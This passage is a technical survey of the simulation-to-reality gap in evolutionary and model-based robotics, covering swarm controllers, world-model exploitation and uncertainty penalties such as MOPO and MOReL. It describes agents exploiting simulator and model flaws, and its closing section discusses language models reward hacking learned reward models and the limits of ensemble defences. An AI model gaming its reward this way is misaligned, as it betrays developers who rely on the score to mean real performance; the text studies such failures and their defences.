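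| Carry imaginary food to a nest | Number of round trips | 180 s |
| Gather in a shelter | Robots inside, added up over time | 180 s |
| Pass through a gate from north to south | Correct passages minus wrong ones | 120 s |

Each design method produced ten controllers per task, so luck affected the results much less than in the earlier study. Ten methods and five tasks gave 500 controllers. Designing each one could take up to 200,000 simulations, or nearly a year of simulated swarm time on average. Running all 500 once on the robots takes about 22 hours, not counting preparation.

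In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better, and every design method beat the random walk. On the robots, all the neural methods lost a large part of their performance and were at best slightly better than the random walk. Chocolate lost less and did significantly better than all of them, including those that had beaten it in simulation. The small differences among the neural methods disappeared on the robots, so using simulation to choose between CMA-ES and EvoStick would not have improved the robots' performance.

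All the methods used simulated noise and random starting conditions, and the simulator's robot models came from measurements of real e-pucks. Despite these precautions, the neural controllers lost most of their advantage.

The random walk scored about the same in simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator is reasonably accurate and that optimization causes much of the performance loss. But small errors affect a random walk unusually little, because a robot that turns slightly too far is still walking at random. Its stable score is therefore weak evidence of how well the simulator predicts coordinated movement.

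### How a circular path can reverse a ranking

Videos show that the robots controlled by neural networks all followed orderly circular paths in simulation, but on the floor some followed squashed, irregular ones. Hasselmann and colleagues think this failure probably happened because real robots differ slightly in their sensors and motors, whereas the simulated ones were identical.

The geometry of a two-wheeled robot makes such differences important. If its wheels are a distance *d* apart and move at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, with *v*₂ the faster, it drives in a circle of radius

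*R* = (*d*/2)(*v*₂ + *v*₁)/(*v*₂ − *v*₁).

Suppose the wheels are 5 cm apart and the controller sets them to 10 and 11 cm/s. The robot's turning radius is 2.5 × 21/1 = 52.5 cm. If the faster wheel of one robot runs 2% slow, its speed is 10.78 cm/s and the radius grows to about 67 cm. If it runs 2% fast, the radius shrinks to about 43 cm. The error is large because the radius depends on the small difference between the two speeds.

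In simulation, 20 identical robots can circle together and pass through a gate repeatedly. Real robots each follow a different circle, so they drift into one another and into the walls. Simulated robots slip past such obstacles, but real ones get stuck more easily, probably because the simulator models friction inaccurately. The stuck robots then form a crowd that blocks others.

A module that drives towards a light is much less sensitive to wheel errors. A robot with one slow wheel veers off course, but its light sensors detect the change and it turns back. A controller made of such modules may score slightly lower than the circling one in simulation but much higher on the robots. The circling controller is a mild simulator exploit because it depends on two false features of the simulator, identical robots and slippery contact. Hasselmann and colleagues report the discrepancies but do not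 trace any controller's score to them.

Noise that changes at every time step might not prevent this, because it largely averages out over a full circle. Jakobi's T-maze simulator gave the wheels a random offset that stayed fixed for a whole trial. For a swarm, each robot would need its own offset.

### The overfitting account

IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory that ran these comparisons, attributes the results to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model learns accidental details of its training data and then does badly on new data. Ligot, Hasselmann and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic design of robot swarms*, treat the simulator as the training data and reality as the test. On this view, a neural network can be too powerful because it can fit peculiarities of the simulator.

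Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

*expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.*

Bias is the error that remains because a method cannot represent the right answer. Variance is how much the method's answer changes depending on which training data it gets. Flexible methods usually have low bias and high variance, while restricted methods usually have high bias and low variance. In robot design, a restricted method may be unable to produce the best behaviour, but it also has fewer ways of adapting to the simulator's errors. For example, Chocolate has no module for driving in a precise circle, so its controllers cannot come to depend on doing so.

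Some of the best support for this account comes from the human designers in the 2015 study. They used no neural networks, yet their controllers transferred better when the designers had to use modules.

Which kind of restriction matters is less clear. In the 2021 study, the smallest networks had 50 weights and those with an extra layer had about 350, but both did equally badly on the robots. Perhaps 50 weights are already enough to overfit. The modular space is also large by one measure, since the twelve modules can be combined in more than 10¹⁵ ways. The important restriction may be that a modular controller cannot adjust the wheels directly. Experts also wrote the modules and built obstacle avoidance into nearly all the behaviours, so Chocolate has built-in knowledge that the neural networks have to learn in simulation.

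In *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen had a single e-puck find its way through a maze with two successive turns, each signalled by a flashing light. In one version, an evolved network chose among three programmed behaviours: following a wall, turning left and turning right. In the other, the network drove the wheels directly. After 30 evolutionary runs of each version, the team tested the five best controllers 16 times each on the robot.

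| Version | Average of all 30 runs in simulation | Five best in simulation | Same five on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed behaviours | 87% solved | 98% | 95% |
| Direct control of the wheels | 42% solved | 79% | 81% |

Neither version's performance dropped much on average. The performance of one directly controlled robot fell from 79% to 56%, but two others solved the maze every time. Restriction helped mainly by making good controllers easier to find. Careful simulation may have been enough for a slow robot in a corridor with no other robots in its way.

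### What pre-made modules cannot do

Restricting evolution to programmed behaviours can also make robots slower. In the maze, the directly controlled robots sometimes finished faster because they could cut corners and keep moving as they turned. The others had to stop and rotate through 90 degrees, because evolution could not produce a smooth turn from their three programmed behaviours.

The network-forming task may show the same drawback in a swarm. EvoStick did better than Vanilla on this task because Vanilla transferred poorly and perhaps also because Vanilla's modules suited the task less well. But the person using those modules did as well as EvoStick, so the modules could produce a good solution that Vanilla's search had missed. Chocolate later matched that person's result.

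Modular methods are also harder to set up than neuroevolution because, as Hasselmann's thesis notes, writing the modules requires expertise in swarm robotics. When robots gain new sensors or actuators, a neural method can add inputs and outputs, but a modular method needs a designer who can anticipate which behaviours will be useful. In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, which concerns robots that coordinate by leaving traces in their surroundings, the neural method is an adaptation of EvoStick with 61 inputs, 7 outputs and 427 weights.

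Researchers could instead restrict the neural networks. Hasselmann and colleagues recommend regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. One example is stopping evolution early, which they report has shown some promise for swarms.

### Evolving in one simulator and testing in another

If the reality gap is a form of overfitting, it should also appear between two simulators. Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, tested this by designing controllers in one simulation model and evaluating them in another, which they called a pseudo-reality. Performance fell, and some rankings reversed. They use the term "rank inversion" for cases where one controller beats another in simulation but does worse on the robots.

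Their later paper, *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, describes in more detail how EvoStick, Vanilla and Chocolate performed at foraging and gathering. In foraging, EvoStick's controllers did significantly worse in model B than in model A, where they had evolved. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 3 in 10⁶⁷.

In this experiment by Ligot and Birattari, performance fell even though the second model was no more complex than the first. A difference between the two worlds is therefore enough to produce a reality gap, which people often attribute to simulators being too simple. The light-seeking Khepera that evolved with doubled noise is an earlier example, because its simulator was noisier than the real world.

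The first experiment is weakened by the fact that Ligot and Birattari chose model B by trial and error to reproduce earlier results from real robots. In a second experiment, they sampled many models around model A and got similar results. These experiments show that a gap can occur without missing complexity, but they don't show that missing complexity is unimportant on real robots. Badly modelled friction probably contributed a great deal to the clusters of stuck e-pucks.

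Researchers can also use the test before building anything, by evaluating their controllers in several altered simulators, or pseudo-realities, and discarding the controllers that fail. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) compares several ways of predicting real performance from simulation alone. Ligot's thesis reports that predictions from pseudo-realities were more accurate than those from current practice.

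This works like a randomized simulator, except that the variation comes after the design is finished, so evolution cannot adapt to it. Like randomization, it misses errors that all the simulators share. Researchers who keep redesigning their controllers until they pass will also gradually fit them to the test.

### Following the gap through 100 generations

If selection gradually favors controllers that exploit the simulator's errors, overfitting should worsen as evolution continues, and late controllers should lose a larger share of their performance on the robot than early ones. Simulator inaccuracy alone might reduce the performance of both by a similar share.

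Van Diggelen, Ferrante and colleagues evolved gaits for six different modular robots to study when the gap appears and how it develops (*The Influence of Robot Traits and Evolutionary Dynamics on the Reality Gap*). They made 31 runs, each with 60 individuals and 100 generations. On physical copies of the robots, they tested the median controller rather than the best, which reduces the effect of lucky errors.

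The team looked for predictors of the gap in the progress of evolution, the shape of the robot's body, and its behaviour. The body measures included symmetry and the number of limbs. The behavioural measures included how much the robot tilted and how fast its centre of mass moved up and down.

Van Diggelen and colleagues used the results to derive a simple rule and ran evolution again with it. Any robot whose vertical speed exceeded 4 cm/s received a fitness of zero. Like the transferability approach, the rule steers evolution away from behaviours that are hard to simulate, but it needs no physical tests once the threshold is known. It restricts behaviour directly and leaves the controller as flexible as before. However, it also rejects any bouncing gait that would have worked on the real robot, and a threshold derived from six slow modular robots may not suit other machines.

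### Comparisons since 2025

Recent studies still do not always test every method on physical robots, but *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) does. Its controllers learned to imitate demonstrations, some from people and some from controllers trained by reinforcement learning. On real TurtleBot 4 robots, the two sources of demonstrations led to similar performance. Nearly all the swarms behaved recognizably as intended, although one that should have spread out gathered together instead.

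The physical robots had protective software, missing from the simulator, that slowed them or turned them away when they came too close to one another. The software lowered performance in some tasks but improved it in one that required the robots to control their speed. A comparison on that task alone would have suggested that transfer improves controllers. Another task was impossible on the real robots because they had no ground sensor.

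All the Brussels group's swarm comparisons described above used e-pucks, and a ranking of methods on one robot may not hold on another. In *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues therefore extend the idea of transfer from controllers to design methods, and investigate whether a method also works on a different platform.

*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) compares swarm controllers from two optimizers, one of them CMA-ES. It relies on simulation to test how robust the controllers are to changes in the swarm and its surroundings, partly because large physical experiments are hard to repeat exactly. But the 2021 study found that differences between optimizers, including CMA-ES, disappeared on real robots, so the ranking of two optimizers in simulation is weak evidence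 about which one to use on hardware.

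## The same failure in learned world models

People wrote the equations for nearly all the simulators described so far, even when they later adjusted the settings using measurements from a robot. A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings of what happened after each action. The tables of sampled sensor readings for the Khepera also replaced equations with data, but a world model can cover a whole environment, including camera images. It also predicts what will happen in situations nobody recorded, and those predictions can be badly wrong.

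### Training an agent inside a learned model

Researchers usually proceed in five steps:

1. They run a robot or a game with some existing controller and record each state *s*, each action *a* and the state that followed.
2. A network learns to predict the next state from *s* and *a*.
3. The agent acts in the network instead of the real environment. Each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction, which produces an imagined trajectory, or rollout.
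4. Reinforcement learning or evolution improves the agent's policy according to its score in these rollouts.
5. The researchers run the finished policy in the real environment.

This takes far less real experience than learning by trial and error in reality. *RENEW* (2026) describes the main weakness, model exploitation, which is a simulator exploit in a learned model.

Training selects for favourable errors in a learned model as it does in a hand-written simulator, but the errors are in different places. A learned model is least accurate where it has few recordings, and *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that policy optimization tends to exploit those regions, which leads to catastrophic failures. Suppose all the recordings show a robot walking at up to 0.5 m/s, so the network has to extrapolate to 1 m/s. If it wrongly predicts a fall, training avoids that speed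 and nobody notices the error. If it wrongly predicts a stable walk, training moves towards that speed. As the policy improves, it moves away from the recorded behaviour, so the model can become less reliable.

### Fireballs that disappeared

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the best-known case in a 2018 paper, *World Models*, which has the same title as the later survey. They trained an agent in a learned version of a level from the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs that the agent has to dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

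An agent acting at random first played 10,000 games. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers and received the compressed frame and the second network's internal state. Ha and Schmidhuber used CMA-ES, one of the algorithms in the later swarm comparison, to evolve the controller for survival time without having it play the real game.

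In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game, so this is a simulator exploit in the strict sense. Evolution found it even though the model had learned to imitate other parts of the game quite well, including walls and several fireballs at once.

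Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The model was approximate, so it sometimes produced events that the game's rules don't allow. The controller also had access to the model's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. A robot in an ordinary physics simulator normally receives only sensor readings, so it has less information to help it find such flaws.

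### Scores at five levels of randomness

Their remedy was to make the model more random. The second network gives probabilities for several possible outcomes in the next frame, such as a monster firing or not firing, and the software draws one of them. At a low setting of a parameter called temperature, the software almost always picks the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely outcomes more often.

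| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the model and slightly worse than random actions in the game. At 0.10, the monsters in the model did not fire whatever the agent did, because firing was never the most likely next event. Nearly every controller would have survived without finding a trick, so selecting for high scores did not favor controllers that could dodge.

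At temperatures above 1, the controllers scored higher in the game than in the model. At 1.15, the model's fireballs moved less predictably than the game's, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Tricks that depended on one precise prediction no longer worked reliably, so evolution favoured controllers that dodged the fireballs. These controllers scored 19% higher in the game than in the model and beat the best published score of 820. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controllers learned less, although they just passed the threshold.

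The two scores were closest at a temperature of 1.30, where they differed by 21 steps, but the best player came from 1.15. As with the evolved gaits, the controller with the smallest reality gap was not the most useful one. The table also fits the naval researchers' old advice that too much noise is safer than too little, since the highest temperature produced a passable player and the lowest a useless one. However, the "real" environment was another computer program. The ± figures for the real game also describe variation between games, so they do not show how much the results would change if evolution were run again. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version, also concludes that a higher temperature helps prevent the controller from exploiting the model's flaws.

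### Why better models do not remove the problem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure mathematically. A model is exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality, which is the same idea as the swarm researchers' "rank inversion." The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it still ranks all policies correctly or, trivially, all policies score the same.

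The argument is that if the real score and the model's score improve fastest in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one score and lower the other. The model then misranks the policies before and after the change. This can be avoided only if the two directions agree at every policy, in which case the model ranks all policies correctly. The result also holds among policies close to the best.

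This is weaker than it sounds. The misranked pair may differ by a negligible amount, and the proof does not show that training will find it. The paper therefore also derives a limit on how large a misranking can be. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, and let *h* be the number of steps that effectively count towards the score. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the model and reality cannot prefer opposite policies by more than about

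*h*²δ.

With δ = 0.001 and a horizon of 10 steps, the limit is 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible score of 10. With 100 steps, it is 10, or 10% of the highest possible score of 100. With 1,000 steps, the limit equals the highest possible score, so it rules nothing out. The true misrankings may be much smaller than the limit, and the proof covers only a finite number of states and actions. Still, the proof shows why a model that is accurate one step ahead can be unsafe for long plans.

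### Ensembles and short rollouts

One defence is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. Where there are many recordings, the networks make similar predictions. Elsewhere there is little data to constrain the predictions, so they often differ. If a randomly chosen network predicts each step, a policy that relies on one network's mistake will not score well consistently. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* also uses the ensemble to decide when to stop training. It reports using a hundredth of the real data to match the performance of methods that learn without a model.

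*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) adds a limit on the length of rollouts. Its method, MBPO, starts each rollout from a recorded real state and continues it for only a few steps, so that errors have little time to accumulate. The paper claims that ensembles and short rollouts together are enough to prevent model exploitation. However, MBPO also keeps collecting real data during training, which can correct an error that the policy has begun to exploit. When researchers gave the method a fixed set of recordings instead, ensembles and short rollouts prevented exploitation less reliably.

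Ensembles resemble Jakobi's variation between trials, since a controller has to work in several versions of the simulator. Jakobi had to list the features a controller should ignore, whereas the models in an ensemble differ wherever the data allow different predictions. The designer therefore has to anticipate less, but cannot widen the variation around a suspected flaw simply by changing a range.

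### Penalties on uncertain predictions

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from existing recordings and cannot collect more. Two 2020 methods for this setting address model exploitation by lowering the reward for actions whose results the model cannot predict well.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward *r* with

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*),

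where *u* estimates the model's error for action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one action promises a reward of 10 with an uncertainty of 6, and another promises 7 with an uncertainty of 1, then λ = 1 gives penalized rewards of 4 and 6, and the policy takes the second. With λ = 0.2 they are 8.8 and 6.8, and it takes the risk.

The formula comes from a guarantee that a policy's penalized score in the model cannot exceed its real score. Yu and colleagues show that the difference between a policy's unpenalized score in the model and its real score is a sum of errors over the steps the policy takes in the model. The guarantee holds if *u* is never smaller than the true error in the predicted probabilities and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward. A policy then gains nothing by exploiting the model's errors, because the penalty takes away at least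 as much as the false prediction adds.

Neither condition holds exactly in practice. MOPO estimates *u* by training an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state and how much it is likely to vary, then taking the largest predicted variation. Yu and colleagues concede that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The theoretical λ can also be very strict. If the highest reward per step is 1 and each step counts 99% as much as the one before, λ is 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, so an error of one percentage point in the probabilities lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum for a step. Yu and colleagues therefore let the user choose λ.

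They compared MOPO with MBPO, which has no penalty, on 12 sets of recordings from three simulated walking or hopping bodies. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert. MOPO had the higher average on 11 of the 12 sets, for example 63.3 against 9.7 on one set from a running robot. On the twelfth, from a one-legged hopper, the penalty apparently did harm. MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 111.9. In a harder test, a four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle although the recordings showed it running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly more than the best recorded run, and MBPO scored 14.

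Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard limit in place of a gradual penalty. Four networks predict the next state, and the method measures the largest disagreement between any two of them:

disc(*s*, *a*) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖*fᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *fⱼ*(*s*, *a*)‖.

If this exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent cannot leave. The reward becomes

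*r*ₚ(*s*, *a*) = −κ if *s* = HALT, and *r*(*s*, *a*) otherwise,

with κ large enough to make HALT worse than anything else. MOPO lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the rollout at the first such step.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in the same kind of model without this protection. These policies did well at first, but for three of the four simulated bodies, their performance in the test environment could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With HALT, progress was steady, and the score in the protected model never rose far above the score in the test environment. This is good evidence that the method prevented exploitation in those tasks. As in the MOPO experiments, though, the test environment was a physics simulator.

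Both methods resemble the transferability approach, which relied on about ten physical tests of whole gaits per run. MOReL used the equivalent of a million recorded steps for each set of data. At 50 commands a second, a robot would need more than five and a half hours to record that many, while ten tests of ten seconds would take under two minutes of walking. The extra data makes it possible to assess every step, but only through ensemble disagreement, which is an indirect sign of the error that a physical test measures directly.

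*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) disputes that model errors are the main cause of failure in this setting. It replaced the learned model with the environment's true dynamics, which left no model errors to exploit. If model errors were the problem, every method should have done at least as well as before, but all the methods that rely on such penalties failed completely on most environments.

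The paper attributes the failure to the short rollouts. Some states appear only at the end of rollouts, so training never corrects its estimates of the reward that would follow them. If one of these estimates is too high, the policy learns to head for that state. The penalties may have helped in earlier experiments partly by keeping policies away from such states. A policy that collapses after offline training therefore may not have exploited false physics. Experimenters who have the true dynamics can check by running the same training with them.

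### Fresh data from the real robot

The third remedy is to run the policy in the real environment, add the new data to the earlier recordings, and retrain the model. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating this process for harder tasks, although one round was enough for theirs. They also suggested rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, so that it collects more informative data. Bongard and Lipson had the same purpose when they chose tests on which their candidate models disagreed.

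*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) applied this to an exploit on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that had to grasp and lift a box by a semi-soft handle. In the learned model, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose without gripping anything, and the box teleported into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded the attempted exploits, and retrained the model on the recordings. The retrained model predicted those movements correctly.

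Lipson, Bongard and colleagues had used failed transfers in the same way to correct a simulator, but their algorithm could change only the settings that researchers had selected. A network doesn't have this restriction, so it can learn effects that nobody wrote an equation for, such as the give of a soft handle. But it has millions of adjustable numbers, compared with 17 in Bongard and Lipson's quadruped simulator, and new recordings of one movement may do little to improve its predictions of another. Each correction also requires someone to run a policy that they expect to fail, which carries little risk with a hand and a box but may make a legged robot fall.

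### Gradients and errors that all members share

Evolution receives only a score for each candidate. A learned model is a neural network, so software can also calculate how a tiny change in each action would affect the predicted score. This is the gradient, and first-order methods, like the one used for the G1, use it to train the policy. An evolutionary search has to come across an exploit through mutation, whereas a gradient can lead the policy towards it step by step if the predicted score rises along the way. Gradients do not make it easier to find an isolated error with no slope leading up to it. Evolution found the fireball exploit for Ha and Schmidhuber's controller without gradients, so they are not necessary for finding exploits.

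Gradients can also make an uncertainty penalty easier to exploit. The policy gains most where the predicted reward is falsely high and the estimated uncertainty is low, and training that follows the gradients of both can lead it directly to such places. These exist whenever all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, as in the earlier example where every candidate simulator assumed a hard floor.

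The design of many ensembles makes shared errors more likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots, uses an ensemble whose members share most of their layers. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) points out that their errors are therefore correlated. Training five fully separate networks instead improved the ratio of actual error to disagreement by a factor of 2.0 for predictions 100 steps ahead.

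That measurement came from only four independent trajectories, although 20 others gave a similar factor of 1.8. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. With equal numbers of parameters, the gain was not statistically significant. Separate networks therefore probably help, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from their independence. Even independent networks would miss some errors. Disagreement shows where the data allow several answers, but if no network of that type can represent the true behaviour, all of them may give the same wrong answer.

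### Video models of robots in 2026

Recent world models generate video of what a robot's camera would record. Researchers use them to improve policies already trained on human demonstrations, and still report that the policies exploit the models. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes several comparison runs in which the policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned a high reward in the model. The policy succeeded more often in the model but less often on the real robot.

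The errors can be small. *PlayWorld* lists slight mistakes in depth, contact or the response to commands, any of which can turn a failed grasp into a successful one in the video. A gripper that closes a few millimetres too far from an object and still lifts it may be harder to notice than a box that teleports. The paper recommends keeping the policy close to the original one and stopping early based on real trials. For example, if success in the model goes from 60% to 80% to 95% over three checks while real success goes from 50% to 58% to 40%, the experimenter should keep the second policy. The swarm researchers also recommended early stopping, for the same reason. *PlayWorld* mainly proposes training the model on large amounts of data that robots collect by playing with objects on their own. This data would show the model more kinds of contact, and presumably more failures, than demonstrations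 do.

*HaWMPO* (2026) tries to identify false predictions during training. It works with policies that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. It reduces the reward for any sequence of actions during which the predicted video is badly unrealistic. This penalty resembles MOPO's but is applied to video. It should work best against conspicuous errors like the teleporting box. The slight errors in *PlayWorld* are harder to detect this way because the video can look plausible.

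None of these defences has made real trials unnecessary. Ha and Schmidhuber's table is still unusually informative because it gives the same controllers' scores in both the learned model and the actual environment, at several settings. Reports of an exploit in a robot model often show that it occurred but not how the real score changed during training.

### The parallel with evolved exploits

Several researchers have linked these failures to the older ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites the 1995 Khepera study by Jakobi and colleagues and treats the gap between simulated and physical robots as the same failure. It traces the description of policies as "exploiting" uncertain models back to at least 1996, and credits Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and MBPO with establishing the term "model exploitation".

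*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison through examples. It is a sequel to a well-known collection of anecdotes about digital evolution by Joel Lehman and colleagues, and Lehman is a co-author. Its 26 anecdotes include the vanishing fireballs, placed between exploits of hand-written physics engines and Layzell's evolved radio. In one of the physics engines, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over walls, because the engine let them push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Other agents pushed ramps out through the arena walls. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is common in learning systems generally, not only in evolution.

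The collection is good evidence that the failure occurs under many algorithms, but its anecdotes were selected, so they cannot show how often it occurs. It also groups together behaviours that would transfer differently to a real robot. One simulated humanoid, whose trials no longer ended when it fell, slid along on its hips and hardly used its feet. Dharna and colleagues compare it with a six-legged robot for which MAP-Elites found a gait that works upside down. Neither behaviour necessarily depends on false physics, so a real robot might be able to repeat it, but surfing on a box would fail at once.

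The edge-of-reach paper's objection is compatible with the parallel but reduces the number of failures the parallel explains. Evolution, as described in this field, scores complete trials, so it has no estimates of future reward that could be wrong.

### Learned reward models

A related failure occurs when a network models the score instead of the physics. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then optimize a language model for its predictions. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of prediction errors but did not eliminate it, because all the members had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those that differed only in the final stage of training, much as separate world models did better than ones with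 shared layers. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles, uncertainty penalties and sturdier single models among the current defences. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that disagreement cannot reveal an error common to all members without some outside reference or further assumptions. A physical trial provides that reference for a robot, but a language model would need something like fresh human judgements, which are slower to collect and can themselves be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows a mathematical difference between the two cases, since any exploit of a world model can be rewritten as an exploit of a false reward, but the reverse is not always possible.
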